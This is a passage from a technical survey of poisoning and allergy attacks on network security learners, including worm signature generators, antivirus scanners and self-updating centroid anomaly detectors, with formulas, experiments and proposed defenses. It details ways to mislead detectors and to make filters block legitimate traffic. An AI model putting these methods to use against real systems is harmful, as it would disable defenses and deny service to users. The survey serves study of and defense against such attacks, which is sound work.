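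Let *a* be the number of spurious tokens, *β* the fraction of them in each worm copy, *r* the share of innocuous flows that contain a given spurious token, and *w* the share that contain the required tokens. Each spurious token then scores ln(*β* / *r*). An ordinary flow with all of them scores *a* times that, while a worm copy gets only *βa* times that, plus ln(1 / *w*) for its required tokens. The ordinary flow scores at least as high if

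(1 − *β*) · *a* · ln(*β* / *r*) ≥ ln(1 / *w*)

If each worm copy contains three of ten spurious tokens, and each of the ten occurs in 5% of ordinary flows, then each token scores ln(0.3 / 0.05), or 1.79. The required tokens add 9.43 if they occur in 0.008% of ordinary flows, as the address bytes did in the Polygraph data. A worm copy then scores 14.8, and an ordinary flow containing all ten spurious tokens scores 17.9.

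The attacker can't see the innocuous pool, so he has to guess *r*, but his guess doesn't have to be exact. In this example, the attack works as long as each token occurs in less than about 7.8% of ordinary flows. With five tokens the limit is about 2%, and with 100 it is about 26%, though it would be hard to find 100 tokens that regularly occur together. Newsome and colleagues worked out such limits from the formula and did not run this attack on real traffic, so the evidence for it is less direct than for Perdisci and colleagues' attack.

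Both attacks exploit the assumption that tokens occur independently. Ten tokens that always appear together carry no more information than one, but the learner counts the same evidence ten times. Collecting more worm samples doesn't help, because the new samples contain the same mix of tokens. If the ordinary flows that outscore the worm exceed the permitted false positive rate, Polygraph raises its threshold above them and misses every worm copy. Otherwise it keeps the threshold low and blocks those flows.

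Decoys make the poisoning easier. They don't have to carry out an attack, so they can contain all the spurious tokens and none of the required ones. If they make up half the suspicious pool, the limit on *r* in the example rises from 7.8% to about 19%. The worm copies may not need any spurious tokens. Perdisci and colleagues attacked the Bayes learner in essentially this way.

Newsome and colleagues thought spammers could do something similar by filling messages with words typical of job offers. A filter that learned from these messages might block real offers, and a user who foresaw this might hesitate to mark the messages as spam.

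### Poisoning the innocuous pool in advance

Newsome and colleagues pointed out that drawing the innocuous pool from old traffic doesn't stop a patient attacker from preparing a correlated outlier attack. He can choose his spurious tokens before he has an exploit and send harmless flows that contain all of them. When he finds an exploit, he adds some of the same tokens to his worm.

Inventing tokens that never occur in ordinary traffic also removes most of the attacker's guesswork, because their frequency in the innocuous pool depends only on the flows he sent. With a pool of 100,000 flows and a permitted false positive rate of 1%, Polygraph will raise its threshold above his flows only if there are more than 1,000 of them. A low threshold would be harmless here because it would block only the attacker's own traffic, but the learner can't distinguish his flows from legitimate ones.

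Li and colleagues proposed choosing the collection periods at random, which means the attacker has to keep sending such flows for longer. Cavallaro and colleagues suggested limiting how many flows from each source address enter the innocuous pool, but noted that an attacker may be able to forge addresses in UDP, a protocol that doesn't require a connection.

### What Hamsa's guarantee covers

The proof of Hamsa's bound on missed worm samples counts how many could be lost in each round. Suppose the pool holds 80 worm flows and 20 noise flows, and the first limit on the false positive rate is 20%. Hamsa picks the token within that limit that matches the largest number of flows in the pool. It could always pick a required token, which would match all 80 worm flows, so whatever it picks must match at least 80 flows. If the noise resembles ordinary traffic, the token can match at most 20% of it,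 or four flows. The other 76 or more matches must be worm flows, so this round loses at most four worm flows.

The same reasoning applies to each later round with its tighter limit, which gives the overall bound of 8.75% stated earlier. To reach this worst case, an attacker would have to include a precise amount of spurious content. That amount depends on how noisy the pool is, which the attacker is unlikely to know.

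Li and colleagues also tested Hamsa against a "token-fit" attack. They took tokens from the noise in a suspicious pool and put 40 of them into each worm copy, with different tokens in different copies. The pool had 50 samples and 50% noise. In both trials Hamsa produced the correct signature, while Polygraph's signature missed every worm copy.

The guarantee applies to the token-fit attack because the noise that the worm imitates is still ordinary traffic. It does not apply to Perdisci and colleagues' decoys, which are noise made to imitate the worm and so violate the guarantee's central assumption. Li and colleagues recognized this and said that building a filter such an attack could not influence was an open problem. Even so, the random strings that defeat Polygraph's clustering would not work on Hamsa without changes, because each occurs in only one worm copy and its decoys, and Hamsa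 ignores tokens found in less than 15% of the suspicious pool.

### LISABETH's attack on Hamsa and its repair

Cavallaro and colleagues used decoys better suited to Hamsa's selection rule. The worm copies and the decoys all contain the same fake tokens, but only the worm copies contain the required ones. With 80 copies and 20 decoys, a fake token matches all 100 flows, while a required token matches only the 80 copies and any decoys that contain it by chance. Hamsa therefore picks the fake token, provided it is rare enough in ordinary traffic. A few extra decoys, which contain only some of the fake tokens, keep the fake tokens ranked above the required ones in later rounds. The refining step can't correct the mistake, because the matched flows include decoys, which lack the required tokens.

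The resulting signature matches all 80 worm copies in the pool, so Hamsa's bound on missed samples holds. But the signature is useless because the next copies can contain different fake tokens. This is why Hamsa missed every later copy in the test with 20 fake tokens described earlier. Hamsa also discards flows that match a signature it has already produced, so the worm samples that led to the bad signature are no longer available when it generates another signature.

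The weakness is that fake tokens can take the place of required ones in a single signature. Lisabeth avoids this by starting with every token that occurs in enough suspicious flows and making a separate signature of each one that has an acceptable false positive rate on its own. It combines the remaining tokens into pairs, then into groups of three and so on, dropping any group that matches too few suspicious flows and making a signature of any group that is rare enough in ordinary traffic. For the Apache exploit, the address bytes would become a signature in the first round, even if fake tokens were more common in the pool.

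Lisabeth also produces signatures from fake tokens and noise. In the tests, these signatures rarely matched ordinary traffic. The average false positive rate was about 0.1%, comparable to Hamsa's. Cavallaro and colleagues suggested using a list of known harmless signatures to remove the unwanted ones.

They claimed that Lisabeth resists all poisoning of the suspicious pool as long as the worm has required tokens. This claim is too strong, because Lisabeth still drops tokens that occur in too few suspicious flows. If the minimum were 15%, as in Hamsa, six decoys per worm copy would push the required tokens below it. Their filter for repeated source addresses would limit how many flows each machine contributes, but not what share of them are decoys. The repair still makes the attack harder, because an attacker would need far more noise than against Hamsa.

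### Checking whether a flow is really an attack

Newsome and colleagues proposed screening out decoys with a slow but accurate initial filter, such as taint analysis. A monitor marks all data from the network as untrusted and tracks it through memory as the program copies it and computes with it. If untrusted data determines which instruction the program runs next, the monitor reports an attack. A decoy doesn't trigger a report because it lacks the bytes that would hijack the program.

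Wang, Li and colleagues proposed a faster test, called a packet vaccine, in *Fast and Black-box Exploit Detection and Signature Generation for Commodity Software* (2008). It randomizes any bytes in a packet that look like a memory address, then sends the altered packet to the program. If the packet contained an exploit that relied on such an address, the program will probably jump to a meaningless location and crash. A decoy without a working exploit should not cause this crash.

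Tests like these would keep the decoys used by Perdisci and colleagues, and those used against Hamsa, out of the suspicious pool. They don't stop the correlated outlier attack or red herrings, because every sample in those attacks is a working copy of the worm. They also don't catch harmless flows that an attacker has placed in the innocuous pool.

Perdisci and colleagues did not consider such tests a general solution because, they argued, the methods of the time worked mainly for worms that attacked applications, such as Code Red, and not for those that attacked the operating system, such as Sasser. They proposed combining evidence from several sensors on hosts and networks. Li and colleagues objected instead that few copies of the worm are in circulation early in an outbreak, so a single monitored machine is unlikely to receive one in time, while a whole network's traffic passes through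 a gateway.

A defender who runs the vulnerable program anyway may not need to learn from token frequencies. In *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, Brumley, Newsome and colleagues (2006) started from a sample exploit and analyzed the part of the program it attacked. They wanted a signature that describes the inputs that can trigger the bug, whatever else those inputs contain.

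## Making a defense block legitimate traffic: allergy attacks

The worm authors described so far wanted their worms to get through. Some of their tricks also made signatures match ordinary requests, which can be the whole aim of an attacker who wants to shut down a website. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) defines an allergy attack as one that induces a signature generator to produce signatures matching normal requests, so that the network's own filter blocks legitimate users.

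An attacker needs no worm to mount an allergy attack, and against many systems he needs no exploit either. The block remains after his traffic stops, until someone finds and removes the bad signatures. Barreno and colleagues' taxonomy already classed such attacks as causative attacks on availability, but Chung and Mok knew of no earlier test on a working signature generator.

### How Autograph builds a signature

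They chose Autograph, one of the few generators they could obtain. As Kim and Karp explained in *Autograph* (2004), the system first looks for port scanners. It counts an outside machine as a scanner if the machine's connection attempts fail at more than a set number of internal addresses. Every connection that machine completes in the next 24 hours goes into the suspicious pool. Kim and Karp deliberately used a crude filter to show that the rest of the system could work despite its mistakes.

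Autograph then splits each suspicious flow into blocks. It slides a small window along the bytes, computes a number from the window's content at each position, and ends a block wherever that number meets a fixed condition. Because the boundaries depend on the content, inserting a byte into a worm changes only the nearby blocks. If a block would be shorter than a set minimum, Autograph extends it to the next boundary.

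Next, Autograph counts how many flows contain each block, ignoring blocks that came from only one source address. The most common block becomes a signature. Autograph removes the flows that this signature matches, counts again, and continues until its signatures cover a chosen share of the pool. In a day of web traffic from one research laboratory, about 5% of the suspicious flows were harmless, and they had little in common. With the share set anywhere between 90% and 94.8%, Autograph caught every worm flow in that traffic with no false positives. But an attacker can send harmless flows that are all alike.

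The last safeguard is a blacklist. During a trial period, an administrator inspects the signatures and lists those that match normal traffic. Autograph later discards any block that lies entirely within a blacklisted string.

### Getting past the blacklist

If no part of a request is on the blacklist, the attacker's machines only have to scan the network until Autograph flags them and then send the request repeatedly. If the blacklist covers the whole request, the machines can send fragments of it instead.

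Suppose a request reads `ABCDEFGHIJ`, the minimum block length is four characters, and Autograph normally splits the request into `ABCDE` and `FGHIJ`, which are both on the blacklist. The attacker sends only `DEFGHIJ`. When Autograph reaches the boundary after `E`, the block is only two characters long, so it continues and produces the block `DEFGHIJ`. Neither blacklisted string contains this block, so it becomes a signature that matches every complete request. The attacker doesn't know where the boundaries are, but if he sends enough random fragments, some will straddle a boundary.

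Chung and Mok used two attacking machines and three target pages on the University of Texas computer science site. They first filled the blacklist with all the blocks that Autograph extracted from the complete requests for the three target pages and from requests for five related pages. In each round, both machines then sent the same 30 random fragments of a request, 50 times each. The fragments were 40 to 160 bytes long. Chung and Mok tested Autograph with average block sizes of 16 to 128 bytes and minimum block sizes of 16 to 64 bytes. Whenever the fragments were at least as long as the minimum block, at least 8 of 10 rounds produced a signature, and one signature is enough to block a page.

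The attack worked less well with larger average blocks, because a request has fewer block boundaries for a fragment to straddle. The attack was also imprecise. Browsers format their requests differently, so the signatures mostly affected Internet Explorer, and many blocked every request from that browser, whatever the page.

Chung and Mok recorded the attack traffic and replayed it to Autograph offline, so the suspicious pool contained nothing else. On a live network, real scanners and worms would add other flows. Chung and Mok argued that 20 machines sending 200 copies each would far outnumber these, but far fewer machines might be enough. At the laboratory where Autograph had performed well, worms sent 1,396 web flows in a day, or about 29 per half hour, the default time Autograph keeps suspicious flows. The two attacking machines sent 3,000 flows per round. Flows from a major worm outbreak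 would be harder to outnumber.

### Why other generators were vulnerable

Chung and Mok attributed the problem to "semantic-free" signature generation, which chooses bytes without considering what they do in an attack. Red herrings exploit the same weakness. Allergy attacks are also easier when a system's initial filter is crude, or when it selects traffic by one property and builds signatures from another, as many systems do. Autograph, for example, flags a machine for the connections it attempts but builds signatures from the traffic's content, which the attacker can choose freely.

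They also analyzed eight other generators but did not run the attacks against them. Honeycomb and EarlyBird were vulnerable to much the same attack. Another generator matched the structure of program code instead of fixed strings, and an attacker could have used it to block downloads of security patches or worm-removal tools.

More accurate filters made the attack harder but didn't rule it out. TaintCheck, a taint-analysis system, reacts only to flows that hijack a program. Its designers suggested using three bytes of the address that diverts the program as a signature. An attacker can then send an exploit with three bytes of a legitimate request in that position, unless the system checks that the address leads to working worm code. The exploit does nothing else, but those bytes become a signature that also matches the legitimate request.

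FLIPS combined the anomaly detector PAYL with a monitor on the server. When the monitor caught an exploit, FLIPS searched the requests that PAYL had recently flagged and made a signature of the one most similar to the injected code. An attacker could attach odd bytes to a legitimate request so that PAYL would flag it, and also send an exploit that carried a copy of that request in place of worm code. Chung and Mok calculated that the legitimate request alone would score 0.90 against the resulting signature on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, well above the threshold for blocking it.

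Vigilante was the only system they judged safe. It replays a detected attack in isolation, records how the program processed the input, and works out which inputs would lead to the same result. A harmless request doesn't lead to that result, however often an attacker sends it.

### Signatures that pass a check against normal traffic

Polygraph and Hamsa discard signatures that match too much of their pool of innocuous traffic, so the obvious defense against allergy attacks is to add this check to every such system. In 2006 Chung and Mok objected that the check would take too much time and memory, but Hamsa's speed weakened that argument. Their stronger objection, in *Advanced Allergy Attacks* (2007), was that harmful signatures can pass the check. Kim and Karp had suggested having many distributed monitors vet each signature, but an attacker could target all of them at once.

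Chung and Mok's "type II" attack targets traffic that appears only after the defender has collected the innocuous pool. EarlyBird's designers had already imagined an attacker who knows of an unreleased document and sends fake worm traffic containing phrases from it, so that the filter blocks the document when it comes out. Chung and Mok noticed that much web traffic is just as predictable. CNN, for example, put the date in the addresses of its new pages, so a signature containing tomorrow's date matches almost nothing today.

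Their "type III" attack uses many signatures, each of which blocks so little traffic that the check accepts it. The attack works if the check allows some false positives and ordinary traffic is varied enough to divide into small parts. Allowing no false positives is hard, because even the correct signature for the Apache exploit matched a few innocuous flows in Perdisci and colleagues' data.

### Measuring the damage

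To estimate the damage from blocking only part of a site, Chung and Mok adapted PageRank, the method Google developed to rank pages by the links between them. Their imaginary visitor starts at the home page. At each step, he follows a random link with probability 0.85 and otherwise leaves. The "broken link probability" is the chance that he clicks on a link to a blocked page before leaving:

BLP = Σ 0.85 · *R*(*j*) / *L*(*j*)

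The sum runs over every link from an open page *j* to a blocked page. *R*(*j*) is the expected number of visits to page *j* during the attack, and *L*(*j*) is the number of links on it. Suppose a home page has ten links and two lead to blocked pages. The visitor's first click leads to a blocked page with probability 0.85 × 0.2, or 17%, and to one of the other eight pages with probability 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%. If one in ten links on each of those eight pages leads to a blocked page, the second click adds 0.68 × 0.85 × 0.1, or 5.8%, for a total of about 23%.

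Chung and Mok collected CNN's links twice a day from 16 February to 9 March 2007. A signature containing a given date had a broken link probability below 0.00015% before that date, so it would pass even the strictest limit used in the Polygraph tests, 0.001%. On the date itself, the probability was above 6% by 9 a.m. for all five dates they examined closely. On weekdays it reached as much as 12% by 9 a.m. and 20% by noon.

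An older pool makes the attack stronger, because the attacker can use every date since the pool was collected and the damage begins at once. Amazon was even more exposed because it stored a timestamp in each visitor's cookie, the data that a browser sends back to a site with every request, and replaced it after a week. If the pool was more than a week old, signatures for all the current timestamps would block the entire site.

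For the type III attack on CNN, they targeted pages that few visitors reach. For Google, they used the random identification number in each visitor's cookie, a string of 16 hexadecimal digits. The first two digits have 256 possible values, and each value appeared in 0.33% to 0.47% of the cookies they collected. An attacker can therefore cover every visitor with 256 signatures and keep each signature below a limit of 1%.

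| Target | What the signatures match | Signatures | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN (type II, week-old pool) | Dates in page addresses | 7 | 25–30% of visits hit a blocked page |
| Amazon (type II, pool over a week old) | Timestamps in cookies | 7 | All requests blocked |
| CNN (type III) | Less popular pages | 100 | About 60% of visits hit a blocked page |
| Google (type III) | First two digits of the cookie number | 256 | Virtually all requests blocked |

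An attacker could also block searches for one term. The most popular search term in early 2007, "myspace", made up only 1.07% of searches. The names of three American presidential candidates each made up less than 0.01%, so a signature for a candidate's name would easily pass the check.

### The tests on Polygraph and Hamsa

Chung and Mok ran three of these attacks, the two on CNN and the one on Google. They built innocuous pools from 50,000 simulated visits to CNN or 50,000 real Google cookies, and put three copies of each string they wanted blocked into the suspicious pool. Hamsa and two Polygraph learners (conjunction and token-subsequence) produced the harmful signatures in a single run. In the CNN tests, the signatures blocked close to the predicted share of new simulated visits, with the largest shortfall just under 6.2%. In the Google test, they matched every cookie.

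Polygraph's Bayes learner took longer to defeat with a type III attack because it limits the combined false positives of all the tokens in a signature. The attacker had to spread the strings over nearly 100 rounds for CNN and about 130 for Google. If the system generated signatures every ten minutes, 130 rounds would take almost 22 hours, which gives an administrator time to notice the attack.

These tests show that the check accepts the signatures, but they are weaker evidence about the damage to CNN. The simulated visitors followed the same random-clicking rules as the model, so the close match with the predictions doesn't show how often real readers would have hit a blocked page. Chung and Mok also placed the strings in the suspicious pool themselves. Their version of Hamsa left out the rule that a token must occur in 15% of suspicious flows. With that rule, the attack would need several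 rounds of six signatures each.

### Why the check is hard to repair

A fresh innocuous pool would limit the type II attack, but a worm's author could then poison the pool just before releasing the worm. Newsome and colleagues meant their month-old pool to prevent this.

Collecting the pool over a long period, as Li and colleagues preferred, doesn't resolve the conflict. Suppose a date appears in 20% of visits on one day, 10% on the next, and none on the other 29 days of a 31-day pool. Its average over the whole pool is just under 1%, so a signature containing the date would still pass a 1% limit.

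Lowering the limit weakens these attacks but causes a similar problem, because it makes it easier to get a correct signature discarded. At 0.01%, the type III attack on CNN nearly fails, since even 1,000 signatures would affect less than 2% of visits. The attack on Google would have to match the first four digits of the cookie number instead of two, which would require 65,536 signatures. But in a pool of 50,000 flows, a worm's author has to plant about 500 matching flows to reach a limit of 1%, and only five to reach 0.01%.

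A defender could keep testing signatures after deploying them, which would expose a type II signature once it began to block normal traffic. This takes more resources, and a type III signature would still look acceptable on its own. Systems like Vigilante are less vulnerable, but they need a separate monitor for each type of machine.

### Turning antivirus software against its owner

Antivirus programs also use signatures and often act on a match automatically. In 2014, Microsoft's antivirus program wrongly removed a file as malware because the file contained the signature of an old virus called Stoned. The file stored the Bitcoin blockchain, the currency's public transaction record. It is unclear who put the signature there or why.

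Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2017), in *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*, investigated whether someone could do this systematically. In the attack they studied, the attacker finds out what one of the scanner's signatures matches and gets those bytes into a harmless file on the victim's computer. This isn't poisoning, because the attacker doesn't change the signatures.

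To find the bytes, they altered parts of a known malware file and scanned it again. If a change stopped the scanner from raising an alarm, they divided the altered part into smaller pieces and repeated the test, down to single bytes. They used this method on 9,969 malware samples and five scanners, four of them commercial. On average, 38% of the signatures they derived were byte patterns. Most of the rest were checksums of whole files or large sections, which are of little use for this attack.

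They then inserted the byte patterns into harmless programs, ignoring where the patterns would appear in malware. On average, 68% of the patterns set off the scanner they came from. The share was 95% for the open-source scanner ClamAV but only 23% for one commercial scanner, so a scanner that uses byte patterns can avoid most of these false alarms.

An attacker doesn't need access to the victim's files if some program will store his text there. Wressnegger and colleagues demonstrated this in three ways:

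- A failed login leaves the attempted username in a server's log. A username containing a signature made ClamAV remove the log, along with the evidence of earlier password guessing.
- The mail program Thunderbird keeps many messages in one file, so a single crafted email could make a scanner delete or quarantine the whole inbox.
- A website could set a cookie with a crafted name, after which the scanner blocked the Chrome browser's cookie database and the user had to log in to sites again.

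The first two attacks require a scanner that deletes or quarantines files automatically. A scanner at the network's edge could stop the crafted text if it used the same signatures, but only about 5% of the derived signatures fully overlapped with another vendor's. Storing each sender's data separately also limits the damage, and Apple's mail program already kept every email in its own file. Wressnegger and colleagues recommended that vendors tie signatures to particular file types as a quick fix. In the longer term, they wanted scanners to check that a matching pattern is part of malicious code.

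## Dragging a self-updating detector toward the attack

Many anomaly detectors keep learning while in use, because normal traffic changes. The designers of IDES warned that a patient insider could exploit this, but did not calculate how much effort it would take.

In 2006, Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph analyzed how an attacker could drag a very simple detector toward an attack. Nelson's *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010) traced the question to an email virus detector he had helped build, whose designers had never considered that its training data might contain malicious messages. Kloft and Laskov's *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010) extended the analysis to detectors that forget old data and attackers who control only part of the traffic. Their longer paper, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012),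 added a limit on false positives.

### A center and a fixed radius

A centroid detector represents each piece of traffic as a point in space. For a web request, the coordinates might be the frequencies of all possible three-byte strings. The detector averages its training points to find their center, or centroid, and raises an alarm when a new point is farther than a fixed radius from the center. PAYL and Anagram are variants of this method with their own measures of distance.

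When a new point falls inside the radius, a self-updating detector adds it to the training data and recomputes the center. It discards any point outside, so an attacker can't move the center far with one extreme point. The radius stays fixed. Kloft and Laskov considered this realistic because operators usually set the threshold by hand after looking at false alarms. If the radius also learned from traffic, an attacker could poison it too.

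Suppose an attacker has an exploit that lies outside the radius. He can send harmless points that the detector accepts, moving the center until the exploit falls inside. Adding a point to *n* existing ones moves the center 1/(n + 1) of the way toward the new point. The detector accepts points up to one radius away, so the attacker moves the center most by placing his point on the edge, in the direction of the exploit. With 1,000 training points, this moves the center by about a thousandth of the radius. The edge moves too, so his next point can lie slightly farther out.

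The analyses assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the current center. Kloft and Laskov argued that the attacker could estimate the center by watching traffic to the same server. He can add points but can't change or delete existing ones.

### A detector that never forgets

If the detector keeps all its data, each attack point moves the center less than the one before, because the average includes more and more points. Suppose there are *n* clean points at the start and the attacker adds *i* points. Measured in radii, the center moves a distance *D* of

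D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≈ ln(1 + i/n)

so the attacker needs about

i = n · (e^D − 1)

With 1,000 starting points, an attacker needs about 1,700 attack points to move the detector's center by one radius, 6,400 for two radii and 19,000 for three. The number of attack points needed grows exponentially with the distance.

This calculation lets the detector update after every point. If it retrains in batches, the attacker needs more points, because all the points in a batch have to fit inside the same sphere. He also has to avoid sending too many early on, since they make the average harder to move later. Nelson showed that the best plan is to increase the total number of training points by the same factor in each batch. For *T* batches, the attacker then needs

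n · ((1 − D/T)^(−T) − 1)

points. To move the center three radii from 1,000 starting points, that means about 34,400 points with ten batches and 20,000 with a hundred. With three batches he can't do it at all, because each one moves the center by less than a radius.

The attacker's effort is proportional to *n*, the amount of starting data. Barreno and colleagues also analyzed a detector with no clean starting data, where an attacker can move the center a full radius with a single point.

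Unlimited memory also stops the detector from adapting to legitimate changes. Once it has 20,000 training points, any new point can move the center by at most 1/20,000 of the radius. Nelson acknowledged that this makes the detector much less useful, and Kloft and Laskov thought it defeated the purpose of updating.

### Forgetting old traffic

To keep adapting, a detector can limit itself to *n* training points and discard one whenever it accepts another. Kloft and Laskov compared several rules for choosing which to discard. The simplest, "average-out", removes a copy of the current average instead of an actual point, so the detector only has to store the center. If *c* is the old center and *x* the new point, the new center is

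c + (x − c)/n

With a window of n points, each attack point on the edge moves the center by 1/n of the radius, however many came before it. After *i* attack points, the center has moved i/n radii. With a window of 1,000, the attacker therefore needs 3,000 points to move it three radii, compared with 19,000 when the detector never discards old points. IDES aged its profiles similarly, at a rate that corresponds to a window of about 72 days.

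Discarding a random point has the same effect on average. Discarding the oldest point is worse for the defender, because the oldest points are behind the advancing center and removing one moves the center forward too. If the original 1,000 points balance out around the original center, the update rule implies that the attacker needs only about 1,700 points to move it three radii. Once the window contains only his own points, the center moves about two radii for every 1,000 he sends, twice as fast as under average-out.

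A more promising rule is "nearest-out", which discards the training point most similar to the new one. The center should hardly move, because an attack point can only replace a point close to it. But the attacker can pick a training point with a lot of empty space around it and place his point as far forward as he can while that training point is still its nearest neighbor. Some training points may fall so far behind that no point the detector would accept has them as its nearest neighbor. He has to replace them before that happens, or they would stay in the window forever and slow him down.

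Kloft and Laskov simulated this attack with a window of 100 random points in 2 to 100 dimensions. The center moved at a steady rate in every case, faster with more dimensions. In two dimensions the attack was about as slow as against a detector that never forgets, but in 100 dimensions it was faster than against average-out.

For a rough geometric explanation, suppose each of *n* training points occupies a small ball with an equal share of the sphere's volume. In *d* dimensions, the radius of each ball is n^(−1/d) times that of the sphere. For 100 points, that is a tenth of the sphere's radius in two dimensions but about 95% of it in 100 dimensions. In high dimensions, an attack point can therefore be almost a full sphere radius away from the point it replaces.

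Web requests have many dimensions. There are about 16.8 million possible three-byte strings, and even after discarding redundant directions, Kloft and Laskov needed 250 dimensions to capture 99% of the variation among 1,000 requests. The rule therefore offers little protection for such data. A larger window slows the attack under any of these rules, but it also slows the detector's adaptation to legitimate changes.

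### When the attacker supplies only part of the traffic

So far the attacker has supplied every new point. In practice a detector also receives ordinary traffic, which pulls the center back.

Suppose the attacker supplies 20% of the new points and the center has moved 0.1 radii. Of the next 100 points, the attacker's 20 each move the center forward by 1/n, or 20/n in total. The 80 ordinary points are on average at the original center, 0.1 radii behind, so they pull the current center back by 80 × 0.1/n, or 8/n. The center still moves forward, but the backward pull grows with distance while the attacker's push stays the same. At 0.25 radii the two are equal and the center stops.

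If the attacker's share is *v*, the two balance when v = (1 − v) · D, so the limit is

D = v / (1 − v)

This is about 0.053 radii for a 5% share, 0.25 for 20% and one radius for 50%. To move the center three radii, the attacker would have to supply 75% of the traffic. Kloft and Laskov proved that under the best attack, the expected displacement after *i* new points of either kind is exactly

(1 − (1 − (1 − v)/n)^i) · v / (1 − v)

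which approaches the limit but never exceeds it. This is a much stronger guarantee than exponential growth, because an attacker whose exploit lies beyond the limit can't make up for a small share by being patient. (One sentence in the 2012 paper has the condition for failure the wrong way round.)

The theorem applies to the average-out rule and assumes that each new point comes from the attacker with probability *v*, independently of the others. It also assumes that ordinary points come from a fixed distribution whose average is the original center, that none is more than one radius from that center, and that the detector accepts all of them, even after the center has moved.

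The theorem limits only the expected displacement. Random variation can carry the center farther for a while, and the attacker may need the detector to accept his exploit only once. The variation shrinks as the window grows. With a window of 1,000 and a 5% share, the variance bound that Kloft and Laskov proved still allows a long-run standard deviation of about 0.024 radii, almost half the limit on the expected displacement. That is a worst case, and traffic data with many dimensions usually varies much less in any one direction. Their simulation followed the theorem closely, but it used a window of 100,000.

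### Tests on real web requests

Kloft and Laskov recorded 145,069 web requests over ten days at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute, and used 2,950 of them, chosen at random. For attacks, they used 69 samples of 20 exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing computer security.

They first tested an attacker who supplies all the new points. They chose the nearest-out rule for the detector because it was the hardest to attack. The window held 250 requests, and they set the radius so that 0.1% of the training requests fell outside it. For each exploit, they continued the attack until the detector accepted the exploit. This took about 5 to 88 requests, or 2% to 35% of the window's size.

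The center moved about half as fast as the i/n formula predicts for average-out. One reason is that the attacker has to send actual requests, and there may be no request at the ideal point. Finding the byte string that best matches a given mix of three-byte strings is computationally hard, so Kloft and Laskov instead joined copies of ordinary requests in proportions that came close to the right mix. The combined requests can be long enough to attract attention. To stop the server from reacting to the added content, an attacker can put it in made-up headers or in a `GET` request's body, which servers ignore.

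Next, they measured how far each exploit lay outside the radius of a detector trained on 1,000 requests, and calculated the share of traffic an attacker would need. The table gives five of the 20 results. The two middle columns come from the earlier formulas, for an attacker who supplies all the new points.

| Exploit | Distance outside (radii) | Attack requests, no forgetting | Attack requests, average-out | Share of traffic needed |
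|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin | 0.058 | 60 | 58 | 5.5% |
| AWStats | 0.067 | 69 | 67 | 6.3% |
| PHP Include | 0.097 | 102 | 97 | 8.8% |
| IIS Unicode | 0.153 | 165 | 153 | 13.3% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 | 196 | 179 | 15.2% |

None of the 20 exploits was more than 0.18 radii outside. At these short distances, a detector that never discards old data is hardly more secure than one that does. The exponential growth that Nelson and Joseph found would matter only for exploits much less similar to normal traffic than these.

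Kloft and Laskov simulated attacks with the nearest and the farthest exploit, and the predicted shares were accurate for both. The WebDAV attack succeeded when the attacker supplied 16% of the traffic and failed at 14%. The WebAdmin attack succeeded at 6% and failed at 4.5% (misprinted as 0.45 in the text). The simulations ran for ten times as many requests as the window held, long enough for the center to get very close to its limit.

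### A cap on false positives

The theorem assumes that the detector accepts all ordinary points. But as the center moves, some ordinary points on the far side fall outside the radius, and the detector discards them. Those points would have pulled the center back the most, so discarding them speeds up the attack.

Kloft and Laskov therefore proposed monitoring the false positive rate. If it exceeds a cap *α*, the detector stops updating and returns to an earlier, safe state. They proved that the expected displacement is then at most

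(v + α · (1 − v)) / ((1 − v) · (1 − α))

For a 5% share and a cap of 0.5%, this gives a limit of 0.058 radii on the attacker's progress, slightly higher than the 0.053 under the original assumption. For the WebAdmin exploit, the defender has a guarantee only if the attacker's share is below about 5.0%, down from 5.5%. The proof also requires ordinary traffic to be symmetric around its center along the direction of the attack, which real traffic may not be.

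To choose the cap, they ran attacks with different shares of traffic and measured the false positive rate on 500 separate requests. They settled on 0.5%, since a lower cap might stop updates too often. But 0.5% of 500 requests is only two or three, so the measured rate is a rough estimate. They suggested that a real system could get a more reliable estimate by collecting traffic for a day or so before training. They did not report a test in which the cap stopped an attack that would otherwise have succeeded.

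Someone also has to decide which alarms are false. An attacker might exploit the cap by sending harmless requests that the detector rejects. If the operator counted these as false positives, the detector would stop updating and gradually become outdated.

### How much protection the limit gives

v/(1 − v) is the ratio of attack requests to ordinary ones, so an exploit 0.179 radii outside the boundary requires at least 179 attack requests for every 1,000 ordinary ones. Kloft and Laskov expected this to be impractical on highly visible sites. But their own institute received only about 14,500 requests a day, so about 2,600 attack requests a day, fewer than two a minute, would be enough. The WebAdmin exploit would need about 840 a day. The limit is a serious obstacle only at busy sites, or where the defender restricts how much each source can contribute to training.

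The attacker can also wait for a quiet period, when the same number of requests makes up a larger share. With a window of 1,000 and a 30% share, the formula gives an expected displacement of 0.179 radii after about 770 new requests, about 230 of them the attacker's. A defender who calculates *v* as a daily average could miss this.

The theorem also assumes that the average of ordinary traffic stays fixed, but detectors update because that average changes. If it shifts toward the exploit, the attacker has less distance to cover. The nearest exploit was only 0.058 radii outside the detector's boundary, so even a small shift could matter. The experiments didn't test this because they drew ordinary requests at random from a fixed set.

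The choice of discard rule could matter too. Kloft and Laskov analyzed only average-out, reasoning that nearest-out differed from it by at most a constant factor. They had shown this for an attacker who supplies all the new points. When ordinary traffic also arrives, a new ordinary request under nearest-out will often replace another ordinary request and leave the attack points in place. The pull toward the original center could then be much weaker, and the limit might not hold.

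In other respects the analysis overestimates the attacker. Kloft and Laskov assume that he knows the exact center and can place a point anywhere. In tests with real requests, the attack made only about half the predicted progress. But they also left out evasion. An attacker who first disguises his exploit to look more like normal traffic has less distance to cover, and so needs a smaller share of the training data.

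The limit also depends on the model including other people's traffic. An insider who retrained his own IDES profile would have supplied all of its data, so no other data would have pulled the profile back.

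## Widening what counts as normal in backbone traffic

A centroid detector accepts traffic that lies close enough to an average. A detector based on principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the data varies most and accepts any amount of variation in those directions. An attacker can therefore try to turn one of these directions toward his attack instead of moving an average all the way to it. If he succeeds, the detector may overlook attacks much larger than the traffic he used to poison it.

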